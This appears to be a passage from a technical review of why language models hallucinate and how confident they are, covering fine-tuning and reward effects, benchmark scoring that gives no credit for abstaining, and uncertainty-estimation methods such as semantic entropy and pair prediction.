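If the explanation is right, calibration should fail when a model reasons before answering, because the model can't predict where its reasoning will lead. Calibration did fail on the mathematical problems, though base models were underconfident. For example, if 60% of the runs reach the right total and the rest give various wrong ones, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 60%. To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained small adapters to predict a model's distribution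 of answers from the question alone. Where the adapters predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

The best evidence on the effect of post-training is a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning still minimises cross-entropy, but DPO doesn't. The abstract's claim that reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" calibration is stronger than the theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration after such training but doesn't rule it out.

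### Fine-tuning on new facts

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to guess if the examples contain facts it doesn't know. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, replies "I don't know" with probability 0.9, and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 365 dates. It then trains on an example that gives the date. If the model stops abstaining and spreads all its probability evenly over the dates, its loss on that example falls by log 10, or 2.3 nats. Memorising the date lowers the loss by another log 365, or 5.9 nats, but only helps with that person. Guessing instead of abstaining lowers the loss on every example of this kind, so the model may learn to name a date for anybody, including people who don't appear in its training data.

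According to Kalai and colleagues, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds that hallucination increased with the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data. It also reviews later findings that models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

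If models imitate the unfamiliar examples, developers could pair such questions with "I don't know" instead of the answer, but they would first have to find out which facts a particular model lacks.

### How a reward for right answers concentrates probability

Reinforcement learning can produce overconfidence without teaching the model anything false. Suppose a model is asked many questions, each with five possible answers, and gives those answers probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. These probabilities are accurate, and the questions contain no information that would improve them. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward for each answer, R(r), equals its chance of being right.

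If training maximises the average reward and nothing else, the model should always give the first answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original distribution p̂. The new distribution π then maximises

Σ π(r) R(r) − β KL(π‖p̂),

where β is the weight of the penalty. We can rewrite this as −β KL(π‖π*) plus a constant, where π* is proportional to p̂(r) exp(R(r)/β). This is highest when π = π*. The table shows the result for β = 0.05.

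| Chance of being right | Probability before | With the penalty | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0 |

After training, the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.70 with the penalty and 1 without it, but the answer's chance of being right is still 0.30. Accuracy under plain sampling rises from 22.5% to 28% with the penalty and 30% without it, because the model gives the best answer more often. Greedy decoding would have reached 30% before training. After training, p̂ no longer shows how uncertain the answer is, and repeated samples mostly agree.

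The calculation assumes that the model can't learn the individual answers. On questions where it can learn them, the same reward raises accuracy as well as confidence.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A test-taker may be unsure which answers the grader accepts, but knows that at least one of n plausible answers is right. The answers' chances of being right then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has a chance of 1/n or more. Guessing that answer scores at least 1/n of a point on average, while abstaining scores 0. If the question asks for someone's birthday, for example, a random date scores 1/365 of a point on average.

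The proof, which follows Kalai and colleagues, requires that at least one answer other than an abstention can earn points. A few tests are designed to break this condition. In one question from the Bias Benchmark for QA, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of an explosion, and the correct option for who planted the bomb is that nobody can tell.

Reinforcement learning with the same scoring also removes abstentions. Suppose that before this training the model abstains half the time and otherwise gives the five answers in the same proportions as before. With a reward of 0 for abstaining and β = 0.05, the best distribution abstains in only 0.6% of replies, even though each of the five answers is more likely to be wrong than right.

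A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention scores 0, then an answer with a chance q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L. This is positive when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Awarding t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer also sets a threshold of t. With 0.75 points for abstaining, the model in the last example would abstain in more than 99.9% of its replies.

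Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, less than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some factual errors. They propose keeping these benchmarks but stating the penalty for errors in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

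### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to see how the scoring affects the case for a safeguard. The safeguard was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. The check kept the first answer if they agreed and otherwise replaced it with "I don't know". The researchers ran the test in February 2026, once with the plain questions and once with the scoring rule added to each question.

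In the table, the first number in each cell is the average score without the check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, model told to guess | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
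| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question doesn't state the rule, the share of wrong answers equals the accuracy minus the score under a penalty of 1. The check cut this share from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. But it also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would leave the check out. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score, whether or not the question stated the rule.

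Stating the rule helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's score under the penalty from 0.05 to 0.18. In all cases but one, models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, though not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

Abstaining made no sense for models told to guess, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The small gains in accuracy for these models therefore come from choosing between two attempts, not from abstaining.

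The experiment shows that whether this safeguard looks worthwhile depends on the scoring rule. It doesn't show that leaderboards caused the models to hallucinate, because all four models were already finished and nobody trained or selected a model under either rule. A direct test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare their error rates. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise for benchmark scores throughout development, which is plausible. They also note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, so accuracy-based leaderboards haven't prevented progress. They acknowledge another limitation, that users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

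### Rewards for accurate confidence

A reward can also pay a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani and co-workers, whose *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) Kalai and colleagues cite, train language models to reason about their uncertainty. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, shows how such a reward could work. Suppose a model gives an answer whose chance of being right is a, and states a confidence of q. It earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the square of the difference between q and that result. Its expected reward is

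a − a(1 − q)² − (1 − a)q²,

which is highest when q = a. In the example with five answers, the model would earn 0.09 on average by giving the first answer with a stated confidence of 30%, but −0.40 by claiming to be certain. With an accurate q, the expected reward is a², so it still pays to choose the answer most likely to be right.

This makes the stated confidence accurate but leaves p̂ concentrated. The model would give the same answer in every sample, each time with a stated confidence of 30%. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead targets the agreement between samples. The method draws several answers to each question and rewards the model for correct answers and for agreement that tracks correctness, so only correct answers should recur across samples.

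### Hallucination rates and their denominators

Published hallucination rates often differ because they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. The following rates come from Kalai and colleagues' experiments on SimpleQA without a stated rule, including a separate run with two smaller OpenAI models. The figures for the first four models are calculated from rounded scores, so they can be off by about a point, and by several points in the last column.

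| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% | 25% |

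Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate of wrong answers as a share of attempted answers, but ties for the highest rate in the last column. It answers the most questions correctly, but when it can't, it almost always gives a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-5-mini has the lowest accuracy but also by far the lowest rate in the last column, because it usually declines when it can't answer correctly.

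When GPT-5-mini was instructed to guess, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, an improvement if only accuracy is measured, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If the answers it gave without that instruction stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right.

The blog Live in the Future reports a more recent model's results on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy on the test at the time, and had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate must be a share of the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, as in the last column of the table, because at most 43% of all questions or attempted answers could have been wrong. So roughly 38% of all its responses were wrong. The blog calls this result structurally inevitable,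 but Kalai and colleagues reject that conclusion because a model can abstain.

These percentages don't measure how often a chatbot makes errors in everyday use. SimpleQA selected questions that were hard for earlier OpenAI models, and people also ask chatbots questions that nearly every model gets right.

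## Estimating the gap when the truth is unknown

We can compute p̂(r|c) from a model, but we don't know p(r|c), so we have to infer the gap between them. A spread-out p̂ alone doesn't show whether there is a gap. When someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday and it spreads its probability over many dates, it lacks knowledge, because only one date is right. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would remove it. But when someone asks the model to name a city, it may spread its probability over many names and match p exactly. That uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it remains even when the model knows everything relevant.

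The training loss doesn't separate entropy from KL divergence either. Suppose a model predicts coin tosses with a loss of 0.69 nats. If the coins are fair, the whole loss is entropy and the KL divergence is zero. If each coin always lands on the same side but the model gives both sides equal probability, the entropy is zero and the whole loss is KL divergence. An auditor can estimate δ from samples, but δ may be zero even when the model has learned nothing.

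More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If a training set contains one toss from each of a million coins, about half the tosses are heads whether all the coins are fair or half are stuck on heads and half on tails. A second toss of each coin reveals the difference, because stuck coins always repeat their result and fair coins do so only half the time.

### Predicting two answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) collect two independent answers to each prompt. They train a model to predict the first answer from the prompt alone, and the second from the prompt and the first answer. They compare this to a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer. If the model has learned the true conditional distribution p, the first answer adds no information about the second, so a model whose prediction changes when it is given the first answer has not learned p.

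The method assumes that the model is calibrated for pairs. There may be groups of prompts that the model can't tell apart, and its probability for each pair of answers must equal the true probability of that pair, averaged over the group. Since the two answers are independent, the true probability of getting y twice is p(y|c)². So p̂(y|c) is the group's average of p(y|c), and p̂(y,y|c), the model's probability that both answers are y, is the average of p(y|c)². It follows that

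p̂(y,y|c) − p̂(y|c)² = average of [p(y|c) − p̂(y|c)]²,

because the average of a square minus the square of the average is the variance. The left side contains only the model's own probabilities, and the right side is the squared gap.

If the model assigns probability 1 to a coin being fair, p̂(heads) is 0.5 and the probability of two heads is 0.25, so the squared gap is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For a coin that always lands on one unknown side, p̂(heads) is also 0.5, but the probability of two heads is 0.5, so the squared gap is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. This is correct because the true probability of heads is either 0 or 1, and both differ from 0.5 by 0.5, which gives a squared gap of 0.5² = 0.25.

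With many possible answers, the squared gap becomes uninformative. For an unknown birthday it is 1/365 − 1/365², or about 0.003, although nearly every answer is false. Johnson and colleagues therefore also use a ratio,

C = p̂(y|c) / p̂(y|c, y),

where the denominator is the probability of y as the second answer once the model has seen y as the first. They prove that the share of generated responses to which p gives zero probability is at most the average of 1 − C. For the birthday, C is 1/365, so the ceiling is 364/365, which is the actual error rate. The ratio also allows for differences in wording. If the source writes half of its dates as "3 May" and half as "May 3", the model gives "3 May" a probability of 1/730 at first and 1/2 after seeing it, and C is still 1/365.

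To test the ratio, Johnson and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter language model on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The answers were random true statements, for instance that the digit is even. The share of false statements in the model's output was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. But some values of C were above 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model, and a few garbled answers had values of about 10,000.

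A second test used photographs with labels from more than 50 people each, which gave the researchers a good estimate of p. The better of their two models estimated the average squared gap as 0.054, and the actual value was 0.052. For comparison, they trained eight separate networks and measured how much their predictions differed, a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. This method gave an estimate of 0.014 when the actual value was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the pair method estimated 0.153 (actual value 0.150), while the eight networks still gave 0.014 (actual value 0.148).

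If the model isn't calibrated, the formula can fail completely. Suppose all coins are fair, but a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 and treats the two tosses as independent. The formula gives 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, although the squared gap is 0.04. We can detect this gap with pairs of real tosses, y₁ and y₂. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the product (y₁ − 0.7)(y₂ − 0.7) averages (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04. For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues use such products to correct the model's estimates. Their guarantee doesn't require calibration, but it applies to random prompts from the same source, not to each individual prompt.

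The main practical obstacle is that web text seldom contains two independent answers to the same prompt. Answers from writers who copy a myth from each other aren't independent. The method also measures distance from the source rather than from the facts, so a model that repeats the myth about brains exactly as often as writers do has an estimated gap of zero.

### Putting an answer in the prompt

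Developers haven't trained ordinary chatbots on pairs, but we can imitate the procedure by putting a candidate answer in the prompt and asking again. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Yadkori and colleagues use such iterative prompting to put a lower bound on the model's divergence from the truth. They assume the true answers are independent, so an earlier answer in the prompt doesn't change the true distribution of the next one.

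Let q(r₁, r₂) be the probability that the model answers r₁ and then, with r₁ in the prompt, r₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be its distributions for the first and second answers taken separately. If the truth for the pair is p(r₁)p(r₂), the divergence splits into three parts:

KL(q‖p × p) = I(q) + KL(q₁‖p) + KL(q₂‖p).

I(q) is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how strongly the second depends on the first. The other two terms can't be negative, so the divergence is at least I(q), and we can compute I(q) without knowing p. If the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability and then repeats whichever date is in the prompt, I(q) is log 365, or 5.9 nats. If "Paris" in the prompt doesn't change the model's distribution over cities, I(q) is zero.

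However, this bound applies to the pair of answers, not to the first answer alone. A model might assign equal probability to a fair coin's two outcomes but copy any result given in the prompt. Its mutual information is then 0.69 nats, although the distribution of its first answer matches p exactly. Under Johnson and colleagues' assumption of calibration for pairs, such copying would occur only when the model lacked information about p, but ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee this calibration.

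Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested whether real models copy selectively. They first trained a small model on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and some whose answers changed at random each time. When the prompt contained an answer, the model raised that answer's probability for the fixed questions, even if the answer was wrong, but not for the random ones.

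For real text they had no access to p, so they used a larger model in its place. If the small model was unsure of the next token and the large one was confident, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. For example, uncertainty after "Vänern is the largest lake in" would be epistemic because the phrase has essentially one continuation, whereas "Vänern is" has many. They measured how well copying identified the epistemic cases using AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random epistemic case above a random non-epistemic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For LLaMA models, copying scored 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's entropy alone. For Pythia models, copying scored 0.53 to 0.54, no better than entropy.

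A classifier that read the small model's internal activations did much better, with scores above 0.9 for LLaMA on Wikipedia text, though only after the researchers excluded borderline cases. This suggests that the activations contain some information about the kind of uncertainty. But as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, the labels can be wrong when both models lack the same fact. For example, neither model can reliably predict an unpublished birthday, so the large model's prediction is also uncertain, and the procedure attributes the small model's uncertainty to natural variety rather than missing knowledge.

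### Semantic entropy

The best-known method needs neither special training nor a second answer in the prompt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers to a question and use a language model to group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy is

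SE = −Σ P(g) log P(g),

where P(g) is the total probability of group g. If six of ten sampled answers say 3 May, three say 4 May and one says 1 June, and we use these shares as the probabilities, it is 0.90 nats. Ten different dates give 2.30 nats, and ten identical ones give zero.

Semantic entropy measures the spread of p̂ over meanings and does not compare p̂ with p. A model that matches p exactly on the prompt "Name an animal" has a semantic entropy of 1.03 nats. If a model always gives the same false birthday, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that they don't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, depending only on the random draw.

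Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. The questions came from trivia, biology, school mathematics and similar sets. Most had a single right answer, so when a model's answers differed in meaning, it usually did not know the answer.

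The result also depends on how the program groups answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, report that the method becomes less effective as newer models give longer answers. They attribute this to the method ignoring how similar the groups are, so that two groups of nearly identical answers count as much as two with nothing in common.

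### Questions with more than one right answer

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1, to find out what happens when answers legitimately vary. It used 539 questions, each written in three versions. The first version had a single right answer. The second, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepted any of several answers. The third left out so much context that the model could only ask what the user meant.

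Their score measures how much accuracy improves when a program withholds the answers with the highest uncertainty. Withholding at random scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives averages over the five models for four of the methods. Semantic density combines token probabilities with agreement in meaning.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three versions |
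|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the response | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse outside the first column. Semantic density and stated confidence, which did best on questions with one right answer, declined the most when several answers were right. Goloburda and colleagues also cite Tomov and colleagues (2026), who found that such methods can perform little better than chance under aleatoric uncertainty. A method that works well on trivia questions may therefore work poorly for a chatbot whose users also ask for things with many good answers, such as gift ideas.

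An earlier dataset, *MAQA* (2024), provides similar evidence. Detection suffered much more on questions with several answers than on questions that were merely ambiguous. An ambiguous question can also produce too little spread in the sampled answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" If different readings lead a model to the same answer, sampling does not reveal the ambiguity. The paper proposes generating different interpretations of the question instead of different answers, and reports that this detects ambiguity better with far less generated text.

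Ambiguity doesn't fit neatly into the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A model can't work out which championship a user has in mind by knowing more about sport, but it can find out by asking. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey, calls the two-way division too crude for language models. Goloburda and colleagues' three sources are more useful for deciding what to do next. A model that lacks knowledge should abstain or search, one with an ambiguous question should ask, and one with several right answers can pick one.

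### An estimated hallucination rate

In *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) try to estimate the hallucination rate instead of a score that ranks answers. They study prompts that contain a few worked examples, which follow a hidden rule, and then a new case. A response is a hallucination if it is improbable under that rule. The rule corresponds to a possible world w in the posterior from the training data, and the estimate averages over the rules that fit the examples.

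Suppose the examples in a prompt fit two rules equally well, and the rules give different labels to the new case. The model gives each label half the time. The method first has the model continue the list with examples it makes up, which commit it to one of the rules. The method then checks whether answers to the original prompt are still probable after this continuation. Half of them aren't, so the estimated hallucination rate is 50%. This matches the true error rate, since only one rule is right.

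In an artificial task with known rules, the estimate followed the true rate closely when the prompt had few examples, but it tended to be too low, especially with many examples. With Llama-2-7B, it matched the error rate well when the model classified film reviews, news articles and subjective sentences. It was less accurate on three harder tasks, including one with pairs of medical questions, where the model did little better than guessing. The method assumes that p̂ is close to the ideal posterior, and Jesson and colleagues attribute the failures to cases in which it isn't, so the estimate is least reliable for the models that most need checking.

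The match with the error rate also depends on a setting, ε, which determines how improbable a response must be to count as a hallucination. Jesson and colleagues used 0.75 for this comparison, which accepts only the most probable responses. At that setting, a model that matches p perfectly on "Name an animal" would have a hallucination rate of 50%, because every answer except "dog" would count as a hallucination. At 0.05, its rate would be zero. The strict setting makes sense for tasks with one right label, but when several answers are valid, it again counts natural variety as error.

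### Errors without any spread

All of these methods rely on variation in the model's answers, so they miss a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. If p̂ puts 0.95 on a false birthday and the model's second answer doesn't depend on its first, the squared-gap formula and the mutual information both give zero. Semantic entropy is close to zero, and imagined examples will mostly agree with the false date. A pair predictor that behaves this way violates the calibration assumption.

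Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. On two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with only 0.36 to 0.54, often worse than chance. The score can fall below chance because self-consistent errors have no spread in meaning by definition, while some correct answers vary, so the errors look more certain than the average correct answer.

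As models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this continues in larger models, methods based on spread will catch a smaller and smaller share of the remaining errors. As in the studies of high-certainty hallucinations, an incomplete answer key may inflate these numbers.

Post-training can reduce or remove the spread of a model's answers without giving the model more information about which answer is right. In the earlier example with five possible answers, rewarding right answers lowers the semantic entropy from 1.54 to 0.85 nats with the penalty and to zero without it.

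*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) proposes using token probabilities alongside the samples. These probabilities provide evidence when they indicate uncertainty even though every sample has the same meaning. Consistently confident hallucinations remain difficult to identify, according to the paper. Detecting them requires information from outside the model.

Tan and colleagues used a second model to help detect self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They trained classifiers on the internal activations of both models, using answers already marked right or wrong. On self-consistent errors from a question set the classifiers hadn't trained on, adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. This works when the two models make different mistakes. If both have learned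 the same myth from the same web pages, the second model will probably confirm it.
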